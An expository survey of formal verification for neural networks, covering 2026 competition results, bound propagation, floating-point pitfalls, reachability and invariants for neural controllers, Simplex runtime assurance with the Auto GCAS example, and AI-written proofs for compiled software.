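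The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eleven of the 2026 benchmarks. Parameters are the numbers a network learns during training, and the time limits are averages per question.

| What the network does | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
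| Estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Plans power flow in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 10 min | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Helps run databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 2 min | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifies small photos (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifies small photos (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
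| Classifies small photos (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Generates road images | 0.5–68 million | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Classifies large photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 questions in 2025 and 160 in 2026, with the same time limit. On the vision transformers, it settled 125 in 2025 and 123 in 2026. These results do not represent typical questions, because the designers of all three small-photo benchmarks removed images that a simple method could already verify.

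### How bound propagation and branch-and-bound work

The leading tools combine two techniques, bound propagation and branch-and-bound. Both are easy to follow by hand on the familiar two-unit network

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its true maximum is 1.

Bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. With plain intervals, both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, which proves only that y ≤ 2.

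Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and computes bounds for each. Here a single split, on the sign of x₁ − x₂, is enough to get the exact answer. In each case one unit outputs 0 and the other at most 1, so the bound falls from 2 to 1.

Linear bounds can often avoid the split. Instead of an interval, the tool gives each unit a straight line that lies above its output and another that lies below. For an input z between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which equals ReLU(z) at both ends of the range and exceeds it in between. Applying this line to both units gives

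y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so the tool proves y ≤ 1 without considering any cases.

For the lower line, any αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but some choices give tighter bounds. Setting α = 1 for the first unit and α = 0 for the second gives y ≥ x₁ − x₂, and the right-hand side can be as low as −1. With α = ½ for both, the inputs cancel again and y ≥ 0. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α automatically, much as training adjusts weights.

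Larger networks usually need both linear bounds and splits. Suppose the network has two more units:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum is still 1, but the linear bounds limit each pair of units only to 1, and so the total only to 2. Splitting on the signs of x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives four cases, in which y equals 2x₁ − 1, 1 − 2x₂, 2x₂ − 1 or 1 − 2x₁, none of which can exceed 1.

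The β in the tool's name refers to a way of using the split conditions in the linear bounds. In the two-unit network, y equals x₁ − x₂ when x₁ ≥ x₂. This expression cannot be negative under that condition, but it can fall to −1 over the whole square of inputs. The tool may subtract β(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0, because that amount is never negative when x₁ ≥ x₂ and the result is therefore still a lower bound on y. With β = 1 the expression becomes 0, which proves y ≥ 0.

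The bounds for different cases do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can compute many of them at once. This has made the method much faster, but each split can still double the number of cases. Because the problem is NP-complete, some questions will probably always take too long to answer in practice.

The 2026 results give a rough idea of how much the splits contribute. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which may account for some of the difference.

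### Small changes around chosen images

Most of the image questions concern local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. For an image c and a limit ε, the property is:

if |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then the network gives x the same class as c.

The vision transformer benchmark uses photos of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Its ε is 1/255, so each value may change by at most one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

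A proof of this kind covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, but these are a tiny share of all possible images. In the covered images, each of the 3,072 values can take at most 3 of its 256 levels, so the share is at most (3/256)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁵⁹³². Proofs around all 60,000 photos in CIFAR-10, the collection from which the benchmark takes its images, would raise the share to only about 10⁻⁵⁹²⁸.

This calculation is a little unfair, because almost all the possible images are noise that no camera would produce. Counting only realistic photos would be better, but nobody has a formula for that set. Even among realistic photos, the proofs cover only very small changes. If the light changes so that every pixel becomes two levels brighter, most people would not notice, but the photo is already outside the region that the proof covers. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a network still recognises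 an indoor object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees.

Proofs are possible at larger values of ε, but for networks that classify fewer images correctly. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers to be easy to verify. With ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, his best network for proofs classified 83.5% of test photos correctly and had a proof of robustness for 66.0%. With ε = 8/255, the same design reached only 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get well over 90% right. Even on Kaulen's networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

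The traffic-sign benchmark illustrates input drift. One of its networks classified 96.5% of German signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the test used only types of sign that the countries share. A proof of robustness around German photos could not have revealed this drop, and none of the 2026 tools proved any property of the benchmark's networks.

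Some questions address larger changes. The "distribution shift" benchmark joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that distorts the digits by slanting them. The verifier has to prove that the classifier is right for every distortion in a given range. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Each proof covers one kind of input drift, but only drift that the second network can reproduce, not changes caused by a leaking pen or a dirty scanner lens.

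### Properties over whole regions

Each ACAS Xu property, by contrast, covers every encounter within stated ranges of distance, direction and speed. Another benchmark, cersyve, covers all states within fixed limits for nine control tasks. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cersyve questions, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

These networks have between two and six inputs, few enough that a verifier can divide the input region into smaller boxes and check each one. Splitting each input's range in half gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but about 10⁹²⁵ for 3,072 inputs.

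The type of input also affects the specification. An engineer can write down what should happen when another aircraft is 1,500 feet away if distance is one of the inputs. A photo doesn't give the distance directly, and the value of a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from an image that a person has already labeled with its correct class. If that label is wrong, the tool may prove that the network gives the wrong answer for every image close to the original.

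### How the organisers find false proofs

The organisers do not know the right answer to most questions in advance, so they can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

SobolBox, which took part in both years, can report proofs of false properties. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports a proof if the ones it finds seem safe. Its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, SobolBox reported proofs for 795 of the 1,080 sentence-classification properties. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the properties, so at most 433 could be true.

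On the vision transformer benchmark in 2026, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be a real advance, but this result is weak evidence of that. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a bug that made ACT report too many proofs could easily have gone unnoticed.

The α,β-CROWN team designed a benchmark called SoundnessBench to catch such bugs. The 2025 version contained 50 properties, all of them false, with counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, for 18. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring each tool to output its proofs so that a separate program can check them. Users would then need to trust a small checker instead of an entire verifier.

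### Real numbers and the program that runs

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but hardware rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ equals 0, because representable numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart and the 1 is lost to rounding, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) equals 1. The result therefore depends on the order of operations, which varies between processors and libraries.

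*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A correct proof that SoftSign is monotone over the real numbers would therefore not hold for the 32-bit program.

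Researchers have exploited errors in the eighth decimal place to defeat verified networks. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard adjusted images until a complete verifier only just declared a network robust around them. They then found images inside the supposedly safe regions that the network misclassified when it ran. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor in a network, and a complete verifier missed it.

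In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the problem also affected the competition, where some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published one set of scores that required an exact violation in the organisers' own environment and another that allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, a tool called NNV had reported 190 proofs. It came first with no penalties under the exact rule, but with the tolerance it had 19 wrong answers and scored zero.

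As a compromise for 2026, the organisers run each counterexample in a fixed environment and require its input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but the organisers do not penalise another tool that reported a proof, so two contradictory answers can both count as correct.

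One remedy is to leave a margin. Suppose a verifier proves that the correct class always scores at least 0.01 more than any other. If rounding can change that difference by at most 0.001, the program still scores the correct class highest. However, it is difficult to prove a limit on the rounding error. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Another approach is to verify the program code itself. This is decidable in principle because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer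 of a network at a time.

The proof and the program differ because the formal model leaves out rounding, and verifying a model that includes it currently takes too much computation. Moving a network to a new graphics processor or updating a mathematical library can also change its outputs slightly, even though the weights stay the same. A proof that relied on the old order of operations would then no longer apply.

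### An aircraft engine-life estimator

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed a benchmark closer to industrial use. The benchmark's networks take several hundred sensor values recorded over time and estimate how much longer a bearing, pump or engine will last. An airline could then replace a part when it is worn instead of on a fixed date. Too high an estimate could delay a necessary repair.

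An aviation authority has to approve such a network before it can be used in flight. In 2023, Collins Aerospace and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a joint report on using formal methods in this process. According to the benchmark's description, showing that a trained network is correct and robust is a crucial step towards showing that it has no unintended functions. The benchmark contains three kinds of property, which can help show this in different ways.

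| Property | What a proof establishes | Objective it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Changing 2 to 16 sensor values by 5–40% keeps the estimate within set limits | The network is robust to faulty or noisy readings |
| Monotonicity | Shifting readings by 5–20% moves the estimate only in the expected direction | The network behaves as engineers expect when a part wears |
| If-then | For sensor values in stated ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range | The network is correct over a whole region of inputs |

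In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, so network size was not an obstacle in this case. The counterexamples are also useful to a certification team because they identify specific readings for which the network violates the property being checked.

The robustness and monotonicity proofs apply only near readings that the designers took from a test set. They don't show that the test set represents the flights an airline will make. If a new lubricant makes bearings wear differently, the network may still be robust and monotone while its estimates of remaining life are far too high. The airline cannot detect this directly from sensor readings, because a part's true remaining life becomes known only when the part wears out. To detect such errors, the airline needs inspections and maintenance records rather than a more powerful verifier.

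### The largest networks and language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark. Some let only one pixel vary, while others let every pixel vary.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 questions open on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, over a thousand times smaller than VGG-16. For ReLU networks, difficulty depends more on how many units could be either active or inactive within the input region. If only one pixel changes slightly, most units in VGG-16 probably stay in the same state, so the verifier does not need to split on them.

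ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, deliberately makes verification questions harder by rewriting a network so that more of its units are undecided, without changing what the network computes. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the questions in their benchmark in 2025 and all 120 of a new selection in 2026.

Language models are far beyond this range. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Language models are also transformers, so the small vision transformers are arguably a better comparison than VGG-16. These have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification possible. In September 2026, the NeuralSAT team proposed a method aimed at large GPT models, but the competition does not yet include a model that generates text.

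Better algorithms may narrow this gap, but it is less clear what they should prove. A photo can change by a tiny amount and still show the same thing, but text consists of separate words, so a very small region around the numbers that represent one sentence will usually contain no other sentence.

The sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, partly addresses this. A chatbot may have to say that it is not human if asked, and some of the benchmark's networks recognise such questions. The designers take a sentence such as "are you a robot?" and generate variants with the same meaning. A language model converts each variant into 30 numbers, and the designers draw the smallest box around all the results. The verifier then has to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

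α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. A counterexample is only a point in the box, though, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof has the opposite weakness, since a user may ask the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also covers only the small network of about 4,000 parameters. If the supplier updates the language model that converts the sentences, the same words will produce different numbers, and the designers will have to draw new boxes and verify them again.

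## Neural controllers in feedback loops: bounded and unbounded time

When an aircraft turns in response to an ACAS Xu advisory, the turn changes the network's inputs for the next advisory. The ACAS Xu proofs do not model this motion. In such a feedback loop, each output of the network affects its later inputs, so a small error can grow from step to step. A proof of safety therefore needs a formal model of the physics as well as of the network.

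Take a drone that should hold a fixed height. Let x be its height error in metres and x′ its error one step later:

x′ = ax + u + w

The number a is the factor by which the error is multiplied at each step without control, u is the controller's correction, and w is the effect of gusts, at most 0.5 metres in either direction. With a = 1.2, an uncorrected error grows by 20% per step. The controller applies u = −0.8x. A real drone might use a neural network instead, but this formula is simple enough to do the whole proof by hand.

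### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis encloses all the states that a system can be in at each step. Suppose the drone starts with an error of at most 1 metre. The tool bounds the controller's possible corrections, here between −0.8 and 0.8. It then uses a physics model to combine the possible errors, corrections and gusts into an enclosure of every possible error at step 1, and repeats the procedure for later steps. If the enclosures for the first k steps contain no unsafe state, the system is safe for k steps. If one of them does, the analysis does not show whether the system can reach that state, because the enclosure may also include unreachable states.

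Enclosures can grow very quickly. With plain intervals, the bound on the error is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.5 metres after one step, 5.5 metres after two and over 1,500 metres after ten. Substituting u = −0.8x gives x′ = 0.4x + w, which shows that the drone's actual error is at most 0.9 metres after one step and 0.86 after two, with the bound continuing to fall towards 0.83. The interval bounds are much larger because plain intervals treat x and u as independent, so they include cases where a drone that is too high receives the correction meant for one that is too low.

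Current tools preserve much of this connection by bounding the controller's output between linear functions of the state, similar to the linear bounds in α,β-CROWN. When the physics is nonlinear, several of them use Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. These errors still add up over many steps. Splitting the starting states into smaller sets reduces them, but the number of sets multiplies with each state variable that the tool splits.

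### Verisig: treating a network as physics

In 2018, reachability tools could handle differential equations but not neural networks, while verifiers like Reluplex could handle ReLU networks but not nonlinear dynamics. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) got around this by rewriting the network as additional differential equations. It uses sigmoid units, which compute σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Whether exact questions about such networks are decidable is still open, but a reachability tool only needs sets guaranteed to contain every reachable state.

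To compute σ(z), let a quantity g start at ½ and change over an artificial time t at the rate z·g·(1 − g). The solution is g = σ(tz), so at t = 1 it equals σ(z) exactly. All the units in a layer can evolve at once, and their final values determine z for each unit in the next layer. The network becomes a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with sudden jumps between a finite number of modes, in this case the layers. Ivanov and colleagues joined this system to a hybrid system for the physics and analysed the two together with Flow*, an existing reachability tool.

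Ivanov and colleagues first tried Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must drive up one hill to gather momentum for the opposite one. A controller normally passes if it averages at least 90 over 100 test runs. They tried to prove that it would score at least 90 from *every* starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They split this range into 13 pieces and proved the property for 12 of them in about three hours of computing time. In the remaining piece, they found that a car starting at −0.6 scored only 88. They also proved that a small drone with a neural controller would stay within 0.32 metres of its planned path, close enough to avoid the obstacles beside it.

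### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, performed on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The table gives the best result any tool achieved with the intended control timing.

| System | Property | Time covered | Result |
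|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keeps a safe distance when the car in front slows down | 5 s | Proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight | Stays within limits, or reaches a target | 20 s or 5 s | Proved for all three controllers |
| Simple car | Reaches a target | 10 s | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | Stays more than 100 feet above or below the intruder | 10 s | 3 cases proved, 5 counterexamples |
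| Single pendulum | Keeps its angle within limits | 1 s | Proved |
| Double pendulum | Stays within limits | 1 s or 0.4 s | Proved for one controller, counterexample for the other |
| Airplane | Keeps its angles and sideways position within limits | 2 s | Counterexample |
| Rotating body | Avoids an unsafe set of states | 3 s | Proved |
| Quadrotor drone | Reaches a target height and holds it | 5 s | Proved |
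| Spacecraft docking | Stays below a speed limit that depends on distance | 40 s | Not settled |
| Robot navigation | Avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal | 6 s | Proved for both controllers |
| Pole on a cart | Balances the pole | 10 s | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

These are 23 questions, counting each variant separately. The tools settled 21 of them, with 14 proofs and 7 counterexamples. Many of the proofs took seconds, but CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes for the quadrotor, whose starting states it split into 1,024 sets.

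The two unsettled cases failed because the enclosures grew too large. In simulations, the docking spacecraft seemed to behave safely, but CORA's enclosure of its possible positions kept expanding until it was too large to prove the property. JuliaReach could prove it only after halving the range of starting speeds in both directions. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved speed limit. The controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and each action adds some over-approximation. CORA succeeded after cutting the range of each of the four state variables to 40%, which leaves about 2.6% of the original starting region.

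These systems are small, with no network larger than a thousand units, and the starting sets can be narrow. In the cruise-control proof, the rear car starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, so the proof does not cover the same car at 28. Progress has also been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of five tools on 12 benchmarks. Four of those tools were tested again in 2026 and settled almost exactly the same questions as before, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

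Several results depended on details outside the network. In one collision-avoidance case, the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards an intruder about 130 feet below. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. The single pendulum's controller normally acts every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that it keeps the angle within limits. The property fails in immrax's formal model, where the same network acts continuously. The old proof would therefore no longer apply if an engineer made the controller react faster.

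### Why unlimited time is different

A proof that covers only a bounded time may be too weak for a system that has to keep working. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip.

If the network uses ReLU units and the physics is linear, safety over a fixed number of steps is decidable, because an engineer can chain together a copy of both for each step, as when unrolling a recurrent network. If the physics is nonlinear, the exact question may not be decidable even for a short time. Tools can then use enclosures or allow a small tolerance δ. Ivanov and colleagues describe dReach, a tool that uses such a tolerance and so may report a system as unsafe when it only comes within δ of violating the property.

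Without a time limit, no algorithm can determine for every hybrid system whether it ever reaches an unsafe state. As with recurrent networks, this is because such a system can imitate a computer. A continuous variable can act as a counter by storing the whole number n as 1/2ⁿ. Halving the variable adds one to n, doubling it subtracts one, and the variable equals 1 exactly when n is zero. The modes act as the lines of a program, and Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two such counters are enough to run any program. If "unsafe" is the mode in which the program stops, an algorithm that could always determine safety would solve the halting problem.

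When safety over any fixed number of steps is decidable, an engineer can eventually find any violation by checking one more step at a time, but if the system is safe, this search never ends. Proving safety for all time therefore requires an argument that covers every step at once.

### Invariants and barrier certificates

An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. For the drone, the set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant when a = 1.2. From any error in this set, the next error is at most

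0.4 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.9,

which is inside the set again. The same calculation applies to the next step and every later one. If an error of more than 1 metre is unsafe and the drone starts within 1 metre, it is therefore safe forever, and the proof takes one line.

In continuous time there is no next step to check, so engineers often use a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the state that is at most 0 at the start, is positive in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. B therefore never becomes positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

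For a car at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v and braking with a deceleration of 1, a suitable barrier is B = v² − 2d. Braking reduces v² at the rate 2v, and the car's movement reduces 2d at the same rate, so B stays constant until the car stops. If the car starts with v² ≤ 2d, it cannot hit the wall while still moving, because B would then be positive.

Finding an invariant or a barrier is the difficult part. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that a program can sometimes find one automatically when polynomials describe the physics, though this takes a moderate to high amount of computation. But no kind of certificate that a computer can check will exist for every safe hybrid system. If one did, a program could search for a certificate and a violation in parallel and would always find one of them. It could then decide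 whether any given hybrid system is safe, and that problem is undecidable.

An invariant also turns a question about unlimited time into one about the network alone. Suppose a neural network replaces the formula u = −0.8x. The drone still stays within 1 metre if, for every x between −1 and 1, the network's correction satisfies

−1.2x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −1.2x + 0.5.

At x = 1, for instance, any correction between −1.7 and −0.7 is acceptable. For a ReLU network, this is the kind of input-output property that VNN-COMP tools can check. If the supplier retrains the network, an engineer can keep the rest of the proof and repeat only this check.

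Teuber and colleagues applied this idea to aircraft. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already used an invariant to prove that a set of rules for vertical collision avoidance is safe for unlimited time. The rules specify which advisories are acceptable in each situation. Teuber and colleagues derived the property that a network must satisfy to follow these rules, and then checked eight networks, one for each possible previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". Each network has 270 ReLU units.

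For an intruder in level flight, the tool proved two of the eight networks safe, each in about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one counterexample, the aircraft has already been instructed to climb when the network issues an instruction to descend, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. The tool mapped all the unsafe regions instead of stopping at the first failure, and this took four to five and a half hours for most of the six. Engineers could use the map to retrain a network or to decide where another controller should take over.

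The two proofs have no time limit, but they exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, and when Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

### When the physics drifts

Suppose the drone's rotors wear until a rises from 1.2 to 1.4. The controller still applies u = −0.8x, so the next error can now be as large as

0.6 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.1.

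The set |x| ≤ 1 is no longer invariant, and the drone can exceed its safety limit even though the controller hasn't changed. The worn drone does have a larger invariant set, |x| ≤ 1.25, because 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.5 = 1.25. If an error of up to 1.5 metres were acceptable, the worn drone would still be provably safe, but an engineer would have to write a new proof.

A better approach is to allow for wear from the beginning. If a can be anything from 1.1 to 1.3, then a − 0.8 lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and the next error is at most

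0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.

The set |x| ≤ 1 is therefore invariant for every a in this range, even if a changes at every step, so the proof covers any drift within the range. But it leaves no margin, and fails at a = 1.31. It also fails at a = 1.3 if stronger gusts push w above 0.5, because the limit then exceeds 1.

The same trade-off appears in more realistic systems. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved collision-avoidance networks safe for aircraft whose movements stay within fixed bounds, but found that wider bounds could lead to unsafe encounters. An engineer can choose wide bounds so that the proof still holds under more drift, but may have to make the controller more cautious. If the bounds are too wide, there may be no controller that satisfies the property.

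### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller operate while a simpler, verified system can override it. In the best-known form, the Simplex design, a monitor checks each action proposed by the main controller, which might be a large neural network. If the action could take the controlled system out of a safe set, a switch gives control to a backup.

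For the drone with a = 1.2, the safe set can be |x| ≤ 1 and the backup can be u = −0.8x. Suppose the error is 0.5 metres and the network proposes u = 0.2. The next error could be 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3 metres, so the monitor rejects the action. The backup applies u = −0.4 instead, and the next error is at most 0.7 metres.

To prove that the switch keeps the system safe forever, an engineer has to show that the safe set contains no unsafe state, that the system starts in the set, and that the backup can keep it there from any state in the set. The engineer also has to show that the monitor's prediction includes every state the proposed action could lead to before the next check, allowing for gusts, sensor errors and delays. If the prediction left out a one-step delay, for example, the monitor might switch to the backup only after the drone had left the safe set.

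The proof makes no assumption about the main controller, so engineers can replace or retrain that controller without repeating the safety proof, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. The design therefore suits system changes that affect only the network. The proof is also no harder for a network with a trillion parameters than for one with ten.

The design is still vulnerable to changes in the physics, because the monitor and the backup both depend on it. As a second check, the monitor can compute x′ − 1.2x − u after each step. The result should equal the gust w and so lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If it is 0.55, at least one assumption is false. But this warning may come too late. If a has risen to 1.4 and the drone is at x = 1, a strong gust can take it to 1.1 metres before the monitor has any evidence of wear. In calm weather the result may stay within its limits for a long time, so the absence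 of a warning does not show that a is still 1.2.

### When no backup is safe

Some states are not yet unsafe but lead to an accident whatever the controller does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can't brake in time. The safe set must exclude such states, and the monitor has to switch to the verified backup before the system reaches one, because the backup can't prevent the accident after that.

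Drift can enlarge this region. Suppose the drone's motors limit every correction to between −0.8 and 0.8. With a = 1.2, a good controller can keep the error within 1 metre if it starts there. With a = 1.4, it can guarantee this only if the error starts at |x| ≤ 0.75. From x = 0.8, even the strongest correction cannot overcome constant gusts of 0.5 metres, and the error exceeds 1 metre after five steps. The switch alone cannot prevent this, but an operator who knew about the wear could restrict the drone to calmer weather or ground it.

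A backup also needs somewhere safe to take the system. A car can often stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup might fly in a circle through clear airspace. Sometimes two backups conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One experimental system deals with the most critical threat first, so it may avoid the ground by leaving the area. This is sensible, but the system can then no longer guarantee that the aircraft will both avoid the ground and stay in its area.

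### Auto GCAS: a backup for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses this design on F-16 fighters, with a human pilot as the main controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain in a stored map, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

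In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. This impressive record is a different kind of evidence from a proof, which would cover every flight within stated assumptions.

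The remaining cases partly reflect deliberate choices. The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that took control unnecessarily. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably be enough. In tests, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before a recovery would become impossible. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and at very low speeds. It does the same when it detects a fault in a subsystem it relies on, because a recovery based on a faulty navigation sensor could fly the aircraft into the ground.

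Neural networks can take the pilot's place in this design. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes real-world tests in which neural controllers flew drones through a simulated inspection task while runtime assurance enforced limits on position and speed. As in most such systems, these limits concern the vehicle's safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a safe action can still make the vehicle's mission impossible, for instance by using up the time or energy needed to reach the next checkpoint. A backup that stops the car whenever the network proposes something risky may prevent every collision but also keep the car from reaching its destination.

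## Machine-written proofs for compiled libraries and Signal

The monitor and backup controller in a Simplex design are ordinary programs, and a proof about the formulas they use does not rule out mistakes in their code. A program can apply the right braking formula and still crash by writing past the end of a block of memory. Proofs that rule out such mistakes used to take so much expert time that engineers rarely attempted them.

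In 2026, two projects had AI write the proofs. In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a start-up that develops AI for formal verification, used Claude to prove that parts of 123 open-source libraries do not crash. In November, Google DeepMind used its AlphaProof Code system to prove security properties of a program built on Signal's messaging library. Both sets of proofs are about compiled binaries, the files of machine instructions that a processor runs, rather than the source code.

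### What a proof used to cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 its developers finished a proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. Researchers later extended it to the compiled binary for some processors.

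Proofs have not become much shorter since then. Microsoft is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, its library of cryptographic functions, in Rust. The proofs reportedly take 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 lines per line of code. The big change is how quickly they can be written. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof assistant, quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The team verifies the Rust code as its engineers wrote it, without requiring a special style to make the proofs easier. When the engineers optimise a function for a new processor, the proofs can adapt to the rewrite.

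### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Fuzzing finds crashes by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for more than 1,000 open-source projects. The developers of each library write short test programs that each pass a string of bytes to a function in the library and then exit. If a string makes the program crash, the service reports it to the developers.

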